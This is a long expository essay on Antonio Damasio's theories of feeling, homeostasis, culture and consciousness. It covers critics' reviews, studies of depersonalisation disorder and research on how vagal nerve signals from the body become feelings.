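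A single cell can release a molecule that soon reaches every part of it, but this is too slow and imprecise for a large animal, which needs another way to coordinate its parts. In Damasio's account, hormones, circulation and immune defences came before nervous systems, which then helped these older systems work together. One of the early functions of nervous systems was to keep food moving through the gut. Damasio thinks the gut's own network of nerves, sometimes called a second brain, was actually the first.

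In interviews, Damasio dates the first nervous systems to about 500 million years ago, while Woolfson gives Damasio's date as about 600 million. Fossils support a date in this range, since some animals had well-developed eyes about 520 million years ago, and eyes are little use without nerves.

Nervous systems allowed animals to map the outside world and the interior of their own bodies. Damasio thinks the maps of the interior gave rise to feeling. In a passage quoted on Goodreads' *The Strange Order of Things Quotes*, he suggests that this happened during the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main groups of animals appear in the fossil record. He calls this the scenario he currently favours, and his caution is justified because feelings leave no fossils. The date also depends on his theory that an animal feels once it maps its own regulation, so if feeling needs more than that, it came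 later.

Creatures without nerves also recoil from harm, and Damasio counts this as an emotion in his sense of the word. He suspects that they feel no pain, though some other theorists disagree.

Insects have a different place in Damasio's argument, as evidence that a society can be very elaborate without anybody having planned it. Only about 2 per cent of insect species have complex societies, among them ants, bees, wasps and termites. These insects divide up the work, move workers from one job to another as food supplies change, and build nests with ventilation and waste disposal. Damasio attributes all of this to routines fixed by their genes. Insect societies are not evidence that society came before feeling, because they are much younger than the first nervous systems.

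Damasio thinks feeling supplied the motive for culture, but that intelligence, language and intense sociality were also necessary. Ants may show that feeling alone is not enough. Damasio believes that even simple nervous systems probably allow some feeling, and Hustvedt (2018), in *Antonio Damasio, Feeling, and the Evolution of Consciousness*, takes him to include insects. If so, ants have had both feelings and societies for 100 million years without producing anything like human culture.

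### Homeostasis and flourishing

The idea of homeostasis goes back to the French physiologist Claude Bernard, who noticed in the nineteenth century that a living body keeps its internal chemistry within narrow limits. Walter Cannon, the critic of James's theory of emotion, coined the word in the 1920s. Damasio and Damasio (2015), in *Exploring the Concept of Homeostasis and Considering its Implications for Economics*, explain that Cannon chose the Greek root for "similar" instead of the one for "same" because living bodies work within ranges rather than holding to a fixed point as a thermostat does.

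Damasio extends Cannon's idea in two ways. One is provision for the future, which he explains in Nautilus' *Antonio Damasio Tells Us Why Pain Is Necessary* (2018). An animal with just enough energy for today is in balance, but a bout of flu could kill it. Bodies therefore take in more energy than they need and store some of it as fat. This provision is part of what he means by saying that homeostasis serves flourishing as well as survival.

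He also distinguishes two kinds of control, one automatic and one that works through feeling. A person trapped under water struggles for air without having to decide to, as any air-breathing animal would. She also feels fear and hunger for air. Damasio and Damasio call this experience a bonus, because the struggle would happen without it, and say it guarantees her attention.

Each feeling has a content, an intensity and a valence. The content of anxiety may include a racing heart and difficulty breathing, and its intensity may be slight or overwhelming. The valence matters most, because it signals to the creature whether to correct something, and how urgently, or to carry on with what it is doing. Damasio sums this up by calling feelings "the mental expressions of homeostasis".

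A creature that feels can learn more and adapt to more situations, but it can also make worse mistakes. Damasio and Damasio write that regulation through feeling is "far more prone to malfunction" than automatic regulation. Hunger makes people look for food, but sugar and fat are so pleasant that people may eat far too much of them and, over the years, become obese or diabetic. The body responds to the damage with inflammation, an automatic defence that can make the condition worse.

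Damasio thinks he can also explain why feelings feel like anything. In *Why Your Biology Runs on Feelings*, an extract from the book, he argues that feelings prolonged and saved lives by making the state of the body matter to its owner. He cites conditioned place aversion, in which an animal learns to avoid a place where something unpleasant happened to it.

This is a good reason for evolution to keep feelings once they existed, but it does not explain why a signal that does this job has to be felt, which was Harnad's objection to the 1999 book. In drowning, for example, the struggle for air is automatic, so feeling must help in some other way, perhaps through what the survivor learns. But an animal might also learn to avoid a place without feeling anything.

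### Pain and the origins of medicine

Damasio's main example of a cultural invention is medicine. He thinks it began with the pain of patients and the compassion of the first healers rather than with an intellectual puzzle.

Suppose a man in an early human group gashes his leg on a rock. Much of his body's response evolved before pain did. The blood vessels near the wound widen, and white blood cells gather to fight infection and clear damaged tissue. His body splits a very old molecule, proenkephalin, into two parts, one that attacks bacteria and one that acts as a local painkiller. His muscles contract and he flinches. His nervous system maps these changes, and Damasio holds that the experience of pain depends on these maps.

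Another mammal in this state might lick the wound and lie still, but the man is frightened because he remembers somebody who died of a wound like this. In a passage quoted in The Marginalian's *An Evolutionary Anatomy of Affect*, Damasio says that thoughts about a pain can add a layer of feeling to it, and that this layering probably underlies what we call suffering.

A woman in the group sees his face. She has been hurt before, and Damasio thinks that people who recall a pain get back only some semblance of the bodily state, through the "as-if" loop, and not the pain itself. What she feels gives her a motive to help. She knows which leaves are cool and clean, and she binds some over the cut. She will do the same next time if he hurts less, and try something else if he hurts more. Feeling therefore both prompts the treatment and monitors it.

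Damasio also calls feelings "negotiators". For example, he thinks we cannot understand the great effort that goes into curing cancer, or the smaller effort that Western countries have put into curing malaria in Africa, without considering which feelings drive people on and which hold them back. He also attributes drug companies' pursuit of profit to feelings such as ambition and greed.

The story of the wound is plausible, but we have no record of the first healers, and Damasio infers their motives from those of patients and doctors today. Feeling is also an unreliable monitor of whether a treatment works. Opium relieves pain without healing anything, and setting a broken bone hurts. A healer who judged treatments only by how her patients felt would keep the opium and give up the bone-setting. Damasio accepts this in general terms, since he says that people use knowledge and reason to invent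 things.

Solms made a related point, which he thinks is the most important in the book, in his review *Fundamentals of Mind and Body* (2018), reprinted by the New Center for Psychoanalysis. Natural selection attached pleasure to behaviour that helped animals to survive, but an individual wants the pleasure, not the survival value. An addict gets the pleasure without doing any of the useful things it evolved to encourage.

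Damasio gives similar explanations for other parts of culture. He says the people who devised the Golden Rule, that we should treat others as we want them to treat us, relied on what they had felt when somebody treated them badly. He describes the Ten Commandments as homeostatic, because they forbid killing, stealing and lying, which cause suffering. He told Gardels that governments aim to do for a society what homeostasis does for a body, which is to meet present needs and keep enough in reserve for the future.

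Damasio and Damasio group these inventions, along with the arts and economic systems, under the name *sociocultural homeostasis*. The bottle in the walker's pack is an example, because somebody made it to prevent thirst. The Damasios prefer to say "attempted" sociocultural homeostasis, since basic homeostasis has had at least 700 million years to improve, while human culture has had only a few hundred thousand.

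Some feelings also suit the conditions in which they evolved better than they suit modern life. Anger once protected people from attack, but Damasio told Carroll that political movements now provoke it deliberately to get what they want. Solms adds that people have lived in permanent settlements for only about twelve thousand years, while rage is at least 200 million years old. Damasio recommends using reason to select and control emotions rather than suppress them.

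Damasio expected people to accuse him of reducing culture to biology. He answers by distinguishing the origin of a practice from its later development. On his account, a piece of music or a legal system can have a history that biology does not explain.

### What reviewers thought

Most reviewers were enthusiastic, and the warmest praise came from outside biology. In the Guardian, the novelist John Banville (2018) called the book revolutionary, as far as he could judge. He also suspected Damasio of being slightly disingenuous in calling his idea simple. Damasio's calm tone makes readers nod in agreement, he wrote, although most of us live as if we were pure spirits inconveniently attached to a body.

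Hustvedt admired the ambition of connecting bacteria to human beings and did not find the account reductionist. But she noted that Damasio does not mention the many researchers who already describe the mind as embodied, though his thinking overlaps with theirs. The philosopher John Gray, who also endorsed the book for its publisher, called it ground-breaking. Solms read it as neuroscientific support for Sigmund Freud's view of civilisation, with homeostasis in place of Freud's "drive", the pressure the body puts on the mind to meet its needs. But he doubted Damasio's claim that no algorithm could capture the work of consciousness.

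These readers were mostly sympathetic to begin with. Hustvedt had been discussing such questions with Damasio in public for years, and Solms shares his view that feeling begins deep in the brain. Woolfson was more divided. He found the book bold and important, but he thought its lack of supporting literature was a significant weakness and said it read more like a nineteenth-century philosophical treatise than a modern study.

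Publishers Weekly's 2017 review of *The Strange Order of Things* found "moments of genius" in the book but said that it felt like a work in progress and that its explanations were abstract. The reviewer had some trouble following them, and wrote that the mapping of images led to nervous systems, which is backwards. Twigg's *The Biological Basis of Culture*, an academic essay that compares Damasio with Friedrich Nietzsche, finds that Damasio connects feeling and culture convincingly. It also shows how much he owes to Spinoza, who thought that every being strives to go on existing, and to David Hume, who looked for the source of morals in human sentiment.

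The harshest judgement came from an ordinary reader, whose BookWyrm review, *A Philosophical Exercise by an Uninformed Neuroscientist*, suggests "Everything is Homeostasis" as a better title for the book. The reader suspected that Damasio had read no sociologists, anthropologists or archaeologists.

### Whether any practice would fit

That joke contains a serious objection. Carroll asked Damasio whether Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that a scientific theory must risk being wrong, would worry that Damasio's theory could explain everything. For example, Damasio has an explanation both for the comfort religion gives people and for the wars it leads them into. He replied that more precision was possible, then talked about the difference between positive and negative emotions without answering the question.

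Damasio's comments to Nautilus about communism show the problem clearly. He called Marx's ideas "obviously homeostatic" because Marx wanted to relieve the suffering of people whom society treated unfairly. Soviet rule then became one of the worst tragedies in history, and Damasio described its fall after about 70 years as a homeostatic correction. On this account, both the rise and the collapse of communism support the theory.

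Binding girls' feet in China would fit Damasio's account just as easily, because somebody's feelings lie behind almost anything people do. The custom caused terrible pain for centuries, but the parents hoped for good marriages for their daughters, and the reformers who ended it pitied the girls.

Damasio's best reply is a weaker claim, consistent with his word "attempted", that people invent practices because they feel a need, whether or not the practices work. This still rules out the view that intelligence, language and sociality would have produced cultures without feeling. It could also be tested, since people who can reason but feel little should be poor at inventing and improving things. His patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex come closest to this description, but researchers still dispute why they managed their lives badly.

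To test the claim that cultural selection removes harmful practices, historians or anthropologists would have to measure how much suffering each practice caused without looking at how long it lasted, and then find out whether the less harmful practices lasted longer. Without such a study, the fall of one regime after 70 years is only anecdotal evidence for the claim. In *The Strange Order of Things*, a review for Knowing Neurons, the doctoral student Gabrielle Torre notes that Damasio offers no testable proposals.

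### Purpose without a planner

Damasio's definition of homeostasis raises another difficulty, because it is strange to attribute a desire to a bacterium. seba.health quotes him as defining homeostasis as the processes that carry out life's "unthought and unwilled desire to persist" and advance into the future. He told Nautilus that he meant the "desire for permanence" as more than a poetic phrase. Carroll described his idea as almost teleological, meaning that it comes close to explaining things by their purposes, and Gray thought that orthodox Darwinists would find the view highly controversial.

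Natural selection can explain much of what Damasio describes. Suppose some animals in a population store slightly more fat than others. More of them survive a hard winter, and their young inherit the tendency. After many generations, nearly all the animals eat more than they need for the day, although none planned for the winter. Damasio made much the same point to Nautilus, saying that evolution weeds out systems that regulate life badly.

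He is less clear in the book's opening chapter, where he writes of "genetic selection guided by homeostasis". A Darwinist would say the reverse, that selection explains why organisms regulate themselves so well. The phrase is harmless if Damasio means only that creatures which regulate themselves badly tend to die, but it would need further explanation if he means that homeostasis steers evolution towards something.

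Flourishing is harder to explain than survival. Selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, which is not always good for the animal. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upriver, spawn and die, and no general drive towards well-being could account for this. Such a drive makes more sense in creatures with feelings. An animal that finds well-being pleasant will look for more of it, and a person can make it her aim, so purpose arises with minds and is not mysterious. For bacteria, Damasio needs only the margin of safety that selection already explains.

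Natural selection cannot explain the first cells, because it works only on things that already maintain themselves and reproduce. Damasio does not claim to know how life began, and he admires the physicist Erwin Schrödinger for calling his book *What Is Life?* without taking up the origins of life.

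## 2018: consciousness as subjectivity and integrated experience

In 2010, Damasio explained consciousness as a mind with a self added to it, and Searle objected that this was circular. In the ninth chapter of *The Strange Order of Things* (2018), Damasio instead explained consciousness by *subjectivity* and *integrated experience*, and no longer included the self as one of its parts.

### Perspective, feeling and the panorama

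The chapter, as quoted in the blog post *Damasio on consciousness* (2018), defines consciousness as a kind of mental state in which the owner of a mind is "the private experiencer of the world around" and also experiences aspects of his or her own being. Damasio adds that the owner can survey the mind's contents only in this state.

One of the two ingredients of subjectivity is a *perspective*. The thirsty walker sees and hears the stream from a particular spot, a little over five feet above the path. On Damasio's account, she does so because her brain maps both the stream and the parts of her body that she is using to see and hear it. Her brain also keeps track of how her eyes and head move. A reader's notes on the book compare this information to metadata, like the details that a camera stores with each photograph.

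Damasio calls the sense organs and the parts of the body around them *sensory portals*. *Core-self and affective-self*, a philosophical discussion of his 2010 scheme, quotes him as including these portals in what the proto-self represents. In his 2018 account, they are one of the two things that make a mental state subjective.

The other ingredient is feeling. The walker feels relief when she sees the stream and unease when she remembers being ill. Even on a dull stretch of path, she has some background sense of how her body is doing. Through these feelings, she knows that what she sees and remembers matters to a living creature, and that she is that creature.

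Integrated experience is the second component of consciousness. Damasio describes it as "placing mental contents into a more or less unified multidimensional panorama". The walker experiences her thirst, a stream, some sheep and a worry about the village as parts of one scene, in which she can weigh the thirst against the worry.

According to Damasio, several identifiable brain regions help to produce perspective, feeling and integration, but no single place produces the panorama. It depends on many series of frames, which the brain activates piecemeal. In 1999 he wrote of a movie in the brain and asked how it came to have a viewer. In the 2018 version, the whole movie never appears on one screen, so it is less tempting to look for a viewer.

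Damasio kept the core of the definition in *Feeling & Knowing*. In her review of the book, the critic Diane Stubbings quotes him as saying that the contents of a conscious mind "are felt" and "adopt a singular perspective".

### What became of the self

| Version | What the self is | What it is made from | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | A momentary sense of being the one affected (the core self) | A map of how an object changes the body | Makes images conscious and gives them an owner |
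| 2010 | A process that joins a mind already at work | Primordial feelings, images of how objects change them, and memories | Makes the mind conscious and claims its images |
| 2018 | The organism as the subject of its own experience | Perspective and feeling | Nothing further, since having subjectivity is being a subject |

In the first two versions, a process in the brain produces a self, which then makes images conscious. In the 2018 version, the self results from images having a perspective and being accompanied by feelings, and it adds nothing further.

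This removes one of Searle's difficulties, because Damasio no longer needs a self to join a mind. It also brings him closer to thinkers who deny that a lasting self exists. In *Damasio's Concept of the Self and the Buddhist Concept of Anatta*, Vuković (2025) compares Damasio's view with the Buddhist doctrine that no permanent self exists, and finds that both treat the self as impermanent and dependent on conditions. The resemblance is limited because Damasio's organism is real and persists for a lifetime.

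The remembered self of the earlier books also remains in this account. A person's memories and plans are images like any others, so they can be part of the panorama.

### A friend's voice

A man with a slipped disc is lying on a sofa. A friend who has come to look after him calls from the kitchen to ask whether he wants tea. He hears her voice through the door on his left, recognizes it, and is glad she came. His back hurts. We can see what each part of the theory contributes by removing them one at a time.

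Without perspective, the man would have both the pain and the sound of the voice, but the sound would have no distance or direction. If subjectivity needs both of its ingredients, as the 2018 definition implies, he would not be conscious of the voice at all. But in a conversation that Nautilus published, Damasio told Anil Seth that anyone with a way of getting information from the interior of the body would be conscious. By that standard, the man would still feel his pain but would lose the sense of being somewhere in a room.

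Without feeling, he would lose much more. His brain could still work out that the voice came from the left, and he might even call back that he would like some tea. But he would feel no pain or gladness, or even a dim sense of having a body. The theory predicts that he would not consciously hear the voice, even with indifference, because Damasio told Carroll that nothing can be conscious without also being a feeling organism.

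Without integration, the pain, the voice and the memory of who is speaking would not form one scene. He might feel the pain at one moment and hear the voice at the next, each of them his, but the voice could not comfort him, because comfort requires both at once. It is less clear whether he would be conscious. The 2018 definition lists integrated experience as a component, so strictly he would not be. But Damasio believes that reptiles are conscious, and a lizard's thirst needs very little integration.

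Feeling therefore determines whether a mind is conscious, while perspective and integration seem to shape what its experience is like. A device with two microphones can locate a voice, which gives it a simple perspective, but nobody supposes that it experiences the sound.

Nobody can remove all of a person's feeling and then ask what that was like, but illness and drugs can weaken the sense of self. If feeling makes experience someone's own, as the theory claims, people whose experience seems not to be their own should have less bodily feeling than others.

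### Depersonalisation

People with *depersonalisation-derealisation disorder* feel detached from their own bodies, thoughts and feelings, or feel that the world around them is unreal. They know that nothing has really changed, so they are not deluded. About 1 per cent of people have the disorder. Mild, passing episodes are very common, often after stress or tiredness. One estimate is that 74 per cent of people have one at some time in their lives.

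The Cambridge Depersonalization Scale, a standard questionnaire, lists experiences that patients report. Parts of the body seem not to belong to them, and they feel like a detached observer of themselves, or like a robot when they move. Some have to touch themselves to make sure they have a body. *I sync, therefore I am* (Young, Ericson and Schooler, 2026), a review of how bodily rhythms affect the mind, opens with an older case that William James quoted. The patient said, "I do not feel myself alive." He knew he had a heart but hardly ever felt it beat, and he did not feel himself breathe.

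That patient is almost exactly what Damasio's theory would lead us to expect. According to a 2025 review of his later book, *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious*, he counts feelings about our very being among the primordial feelings, and the patient seems to have lost these. But a single case from the nineteenth century is weak evidence for the theory.

Some modern evidence is consistent with this. Saini, Ponzo and colleagues (2022), in *Depersonalization disorder as a systematic downregulation of interoceptive signals*, report that patients' bodies respond less than healthy people's to unpleasant emotional stimuli, and that the front of the insula is less active in response to emotional material. Owens, David and colleagues (2015), in *Abnormal cardiovascular sympathetic and parasympathetic responses to physical and emotional stimuli*, found that the heart and blood vessels responded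 abnormally to both kinds of stimuli in 14 people with the disorder, compared with 16 people without it. Michal, Koechel and colleagues (2013), in *Depersonalization Disorder*, played emotional sounds to 22 patients with the disorder and to 15 other patients who were about equally anxious and depressed. They concluded that in depersonalisation the body's response to a sound does not match the person's judgement of it.

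These studies measured the body's reactions. In *Striking Discrepancy of Anomalous Body Experiences with Normal Interoceptive Accuracy*, Michal, Reuchlein and colleagues (2014) tested whether patients sense their bodies less well by measuring how accurately 24 patients and 26 healthy people perceived their own heartbeat. The patients were severely affected, averaging 143 out of 290 on the Cambridge scale, while the healthy group averaged 6.

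In one task the participants counted their heartbeats over seven intervals of 20 to 75 seconds, without taking their pulse. In the other they heard ten tones in a row and judged whether the tones were in time with their heart or lagged behind it. They also rated how clearly they could feel various parts of their bodies.

| Measure | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Counting heartbeats (1 is perfect) | 0.69 | 0.71 |
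| Judging tones against heartbeats (0 is guessing) | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Clearness of bodily sensation (1 to 5) | 2.7 | 2.9 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The patients who felt most detached from their bodies were no worse at the tasks than the others, although the researchers had predicted they would be.

Other studies had different results. In *Disconnected*, Schäflein, Sattel and colleagues (2018) found that 18 patients with dissociative disorders, which are related to depersonalisation, were worse than 18 healthy people at detecting their heartbeats. *How Do You Feel when You Can't Feel Your Body?* describes one patient with depersonalisation who was also worse at this. His brain regions were less connected with one another than other people's, but only when he attended to his body. All these samples are small, and patients with different dissociative disorders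 may differ from one another.

The heartbeat tasks are also a poor measure of what Damasio means by feeling. Someone who knows roughly how fast a resting heart beats can do well at the counting task by estimating the time. On the tone task, even the healthy participants did only slightly better than chance. And a person might notice every heartbeat as a thud in the chest without any sense that the heart was hers.

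Michal and his colleagues suggested something like this last explanation, that the patients perceived their bodies normally but had difficulty integrating the perceptions into a sense of self. If they are right, the sense of self depends on what the brain does with bodily signals as well as on whether it receives them. This would count against a theory that relied on feeling alone, but the 2018 theory also includes integration.

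Saini and colleagues used a simulation, without patients, to work out how such a failure might come about. They simulated a creature that receives signals from its body and from the outside world and tries to infer the state it is in. Its heart begins to race although it sees nothing dangerous, as a person's might in a panic attack while she is looking at a rabbit, and it expects that no action will help. Under these conditions it starts to treat the signals from its body as noise and relies on what it sees. The simulated heart keeps racing, but the creature's estimate of its heart rate drops back to normal. After repeated episodes, a smaller rise in heart rate is enough to set off another one, and each lasts longer, which resembles how the disorder often develops.

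They propose that in people this silencing happens in the front of the insula, where the brain combines inner and outer signals, while the back of the insula still receives the signals as usual. That would explain how a patient could count her heartbeats well and still feel detached from her body. Magnetic stimulation experiments give some support. When researchers reduced activity in the prefrontal regions thought to inhibit the insula, patients' symptoms eased for a while. In one depressed patient, stimulation that excited the same regions brought on symptoms of depersonalisation.

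Roger, who had lost nearly all of the front of his insula, is a problem for this idea. If experience became one's own there, we would expect him to be severely depersonalised, but he was not. However, losing a region is different from having another region suppress it.

Whatever the mechanism, these patients remain conscious. They can describe their condition in detail, and they hate it. In the heartbeat study they were far more anxious and depressed than the healthy group, so they have not lost feeling altogether, and we cannot tell from their cases whether experience would survive without it. We can tell, though, that a person can feel bad, and know that she feels bad, while her experience seems hardly to belong to her. On the 2018 account, feeling helps make experience one's own, so Damasio needs to say which feelings do this. His best answer is that anxiety is an emotional feeling, and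 that the patients have lost some of the quieter background feeling of the body.

### When sight and touch disagree

The disorder also affects perspective. Some patients feel as if they were outside their bodies, and some have waking visions of themselves, as if in a mirror. Researchers can produce milder versions in healthy people. *Trait dissociation is associated with dissociative experiences arising from disrupted multisensory integration* describes a mixed-reality experiment in which participants stroked themselves or had somebody else stroke them, with delays of up to 594 milliseconds. Disrupting the agreement between the senses caused dissociative experiences, which were related to how prone a person was to dissociation in general.

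Signals from inside the body can also shift perspective. Young and colleagues describe full-body illusions, in which people come to identify with a virtual body they see in front of them. The illusion can arise or become stronger when what they see is synchronized with their breathing. They may then feel that the virtual body is theirs and that they are in a different place. A similar effect occurs when the visual signal is synchronized with their heartbeat.

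These results fit the 2018 theory fairly well. They suggest that a person's sense of where she is and which body is hers depends partly on the brain matching signals from outside the body with signals from inside it. They do not show that this matching makes anything conscious, since the participants are conscious throughout.

### Drugs that weaken the sense of self

High doses of LSD, psilocybin and similar drugs sometimes produce what researchers call *ego dissolution*. People say afterwards that the boundary between themselves and the world disappeared, or that there was experience with nobody having it. Many call it one of the most intense experiences of their lives. It may involve bliss or terror, so feeling plainly remains, unlike in the numbness of depersonalisation.

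Damasio's 2010 formula would have had trouble with reports of drug experiences in which the sense of self disappears, because it said that a mind without a self was not conscious. The 2018 version can accommodate them more easily, because the drugs may disturb perspective, so that the person no longer seems to look out from one place, while strong feelings continue. But in that case the feelings do not make the experience seem to belong to anyone. Subjectivity in Damasio's sense, which requires a perspective, would then be missing or much reduced during an experience that people call overwhelmingly vivid.

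Ketamine, an anaesthetic, is the harder case for Damasio. In doses too small to cause unconsciousness, it can dull pain and make people feel that they have left their bodies, yet they may also have elaborate visions. Experience seems to continue while bodily feeling fades. Damasio could reply that the drug largely spares breathing, so the brain stem is still regulating the body and may be supplying some feeling that the visions crowd out.

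All of this evidence comes from memory. Someone who remembers an experience without a self has to report it as hers, and she may have overlooked a faint sense of being there. She may also have lost only her sense of her life story and of her body's usual limits. These reports are reasonable evidence that much of the ordinary sense of self can disappear while experience continues, but weak evidence that all of it can.

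### Does the definition assume a subject?

Damasio's definition of consciousness mentions an "owner" who is the "private experiencer" of the world and can survey a mind. An account that needs an owner to explain subjectivity has not explained it. But the definition may only be loosely worded, and we can try to restate each ingredient without the owner.

Perspective is fairly easy to explain. A camera has a position and a direction, and the brain's record of where the eyes are pointing is a more elaborate version of the same thing. Young and colleagues describe another proposal, the *neural subjective frame*, in which the brain combines signals from the heart and other organs into a simple representation of the physical self, which is the "I" in a statement like "I hear something". Most heartbeats go unnoticed, so this representation could function without being felt.

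Feeling is much harder to restate, because a feeling in Damasio's sense is already a private experience. If feeling is part of subjectivity, then subjectivity consists partly of experience. The account is therefore less circular than the one Searle criticized in 2010, but it is still circular.

Damasio has an answer to half of this. In their 2024 paper, Damasio and Damasio write that the subject is "the felt/experienced organism". The organism is a living body that exists before any feeling, so we do not need a separate subject to receive the feelings. Solms similarly writes that the experiencing subject "is constituted by affect". On either view, the man on the sofa does not first exist as a subject and then receive a pain. This explains whose pain it is, but not why the organism's state should be felt at all, which is the hard problem.

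In *Lo humano en la Antropología médica de A. Damasio*, the Spanish philosopher Miguel Grijalba Uche (2024) argues that by presenting the brain as a theatre of the emotions, Damasio falls into a new dualism of the kind he claims to have overcome. The criticism fits those of Damasio's metaphors that imply an audience, including the movie and perhaps the panorama. It fits his theory less well, because he denies that the panorama exists in any one place and thinks that bodily states take part in feelings rather than appearing before a spectator.

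The Danish philosopher Dan Zahavi, who works in phenomenology (the careful description of experience from the first person), takes the opposite approach. He holds that an experience is always given to the person who has it in a way that it is given to nobody else. When the man hears his friend, the voice is there for him, and for Zahavi this "for-me-ness" is already a minimal self. Since every experience has it, he argues, we cannot assemble it from parts that lack it.

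Zahavi and the Damasio of 2018 agree that the self is not an extra thing that has an experience, but they disagree about whether the self needs a body that feels. For Zahavi, the voice would be the man's as soon as he heard it, with or without the pain and the gladness. Zahavi could also say that depersonalised patients keep the minimal self, because they complain that their *own* thoughts and bodies seem strange. That is a sensible reading, but it makes the claim hard to test, because if a patient's report that her experience does not feel like hers is not evidence against a minimal self, it is difficult to imagine what would be.

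Metzinger believes that there are no selves, only the models that brains make of their own organisms. In his review of the 1999 book for Scientific American, he agreed with Damasio that the human self-model is anchored in the old processes that regulate the body. But he thinks the first-person perspective depends on not recognising the model as a model. On this view, depersonalisation might occur when a patient begins to notice the model, so that her body seems like something she is observing. Experience could also continue when the model breaks down completely, as people on psychedelic drugs say it does.

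Metzinger's view accounts best for the drug reports, and it does not require the patients to be bad at sensing their hearts. Damasio's view better explains why detachment from oneself so often comes with emotional numbness, which we would not expect if a model had merely become noticeable.

The philosopher Tobias Schlicht (2018) thinks that we cannot do without a subject. David Hume said that when he looked into himself he found only perceptions and never a self. Schlicht uses Immanuel Kant's philosophy to criticise Hume's conclusion and several recent versions of it, and he also draws on work about how consciousness is embodied. His view is compatible with something like Damasio's organism, a living body that does the perceiving but does not find itself among the things it perceives.

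### Two components become three

Hanna and Antonio Damasio restated the theory in 2024. According to USC Dornsife's *Homeostatic Feelings and the Emergence of Consciousness* (2024), they hold that consciousness in mammals arises from three processes: the body and nervous system continuously generate interoceptive feelings, the senses produce images from the organism's perspective, and the organism then integrates the feelings with that perspective.

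In 2024 the Damasios use the same terms as in 2018 but arrange them differently. Feeling and perspective, which had been ingredients of subjectivity, are now separate components. Integration in 2018 joined many images into one scene, such as the voice, the smell of toast and the memory of who the friend is, whereas in 2024 it joins the man's feeling of his own body to the voice he hears from the left. Subjectivity is now the outcome, and the short formula no longer includes the wide panorama.

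This settles what was unclear when we took the panorama away from the man on the sofa. On this account, a creature with one feeling and one image could be conscious if it could integrate them. The account also fits the depersonalised patients better. If they have the feelings and the perspective but cannot join them properly, their trouble lies in the third process, roughly where Michal and colleagues put it.

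In their other 2024 paper, Damasio and Damasio write that combining feelings with images of the surroundings *produces* a perspective, and that this is probably the biological origin of the self. In USC's summary, the perspective exists before the combination. The two statements are compatible if there are two kinds of perspective. The man's ears already give the voice a direction, as two microphones would, but he hears it as coming from *his* left only when he also feels himself lying there.

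They also put feeling first. Their paper defines consciousness as a principal means by which an organism experiences the state of operations inside its body, whereas the 2018 definition began with experience of the surrounding world. In its summary of this later theory, Closer To Truth calls homeostatic feelings the natural source of experiences and says that they produce subjectivity when they combine with images from outside. Taken literally, this means that experience can exist before subjectivity, a position Damasio had already come close to in 2010.

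In 2025, Singer and Damasio went further, writing that the steady flow of bodily feelings is the basis of an uninterrupted sense of self. They argue that sight and hearing come and go with events and describe the world, so what people see and hear is not part of the self, except when they look in a mirror or at their own bodies. Language and reasoning build on the unity of the body but do not create it. On this view, the walker's thirst is enough to make her a self, without the stream or her memories.

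## 2013 to 2025: how signals from the body are said to become feelings

If the walker's thirst is enough to make her a self, an account of the self has to explain how a change in her blood becomes a thirst that she feels. The loop between body and brain stem that Damasio described in 2010 did not explain this. From 2013 he looked for an answer in the nerves, working with his colleague Gil Carvalho, then with Hanna Damasio, and most recently with Jacques Singer. They propose that the nerves serving the inside of the body are so exposed to their surroundings that body and nerve partly merge, and that feelings come from this merging.

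### From the gut to the insula

Suppose the walker gives in and drinks from the stream, and a few hours later bacteria from the water begin to irritate her gut.

Cells in the gut lining release serotonin, which drifts to nearby fibres of the vagus nerve. When the voltage across a fibre's membrane passes a threshold, the fibre sends a brief electrical pulse along its length. The pulses travel up through the chest and neck to the nucleus tractus solitarius, at the bottom of the brain stem. Fibres from the stomach, heart and lungs run mixed together on the way, but according to Singer and Damasio, the nucleus sorts their signals into a map of the organs. It then passes signals to the parabrachial nucleus, the periaqueductal grey and the hypothalamus, and through the thalamus to the insula, which maps the organs again. The walker begins to feel sick at some point along this route.

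Scientists have worked out the route by combining studies of several species. Berntson and Khalsa explain in *Neural Circuits of Interoception* (2021) that rodent studies have mostly traced signals from the body to the brain stem, while human studies have concentrated on the cortex. Researchers have also reported a direct pathway from the nucleus tractus solitarius to the insula in macaque monkeys.

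Singer and Damasio suggest that the vagus nerve carries the signals of ordinary regulation, while the spinal cord carries alarms, such as pain from damaged tissue. But the spinal cord also carries some ordinary signals. In *Interoception 2025*, Knight and Liberles (2025) describe nerves that run from the bladder to the spinal cord and produce the everyday urge to urinate.

Damasio's papers say that about 80 per cent of vagal fibres carry signals towards the brain, and that about 80 per cent lack *myelin*, the fatty sheath that insulates many nerve fibres. Havton, Biscola and colleagues (2021) checked the second figure in people, in *Human organ donor-derived vagus nerve biopsies allow for well-preserved ultrastructure*. They took pieces of the nerve from organ donors and preserved them at once, because fibres without myelin decay quickly after death. In seven samples from the neck, an average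 of 79.8 per cent of the fibres had no myelin, with a range of 68 to 91 per cent. In five samples from the abdomen, the average was 96.7 per cent. The totals are estimates, because the researchers counted the fibres in small areas under an electron microscope and scaled up.

But not all bare fibres are sensory. In the nineteenth century, the physiologist Walter Gaskell found that nearly all the fibres in the dog's vagus nerve were bare where it reaches the diaphragm. *Pictorial History of the Early Microscopic Study of Vagal Sensory Neurons* quotes his conclusion that these must include the motor nerves of the stomach and intestines. Those nerves carry commands to the gut, and nobody thinks they produce feelings.

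### Why leave a nerve bare?

Myelin, the insulation around some nerve fibres, makes pulses travel much faster. Damasio and Carvalho put the speed of signals from inside the body at 1 to 8 metres per second, compared with 14 to 60 for touch and other signals about the outside world. They asked in 2013 why evolution had left nerves vital to survival without myelin.

They considered three explanations for the lack of myelin. Very thin fibres may benefit too little from a myelin sheath to make it worthwhile. Speed may matter less for signals about the body's interior. Or myelin may do harm as well as good, because it separates a fibre from the fluid around it. They favoured the third explanation and found the second implausible, since a creature needs to know about an injury quickly.

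A bare fibre can respond to chemicals anywhere along its length as well as at its tip. At a *synapse*, the junction through which nerve cells usually communicate, one cell releases a chemical into a gap of about 12 to 20 nanometres, and the next cell responds within milliseconds. In *volume transmission*, the chemical spreads through the surrounding fluid and acts on any cell that has a suitable receptor. Carvalho and Damasio (2019) report in *Non-synaptic transmission and the foundations of affect* that dopamine acts over 2 to 8 thousandths of a millimetre, at least a hundred times the width of a synaptic gap, while hormones such as ghrelin travel from the stomach to the brain. The effects can last for seconds, minutes or hours.

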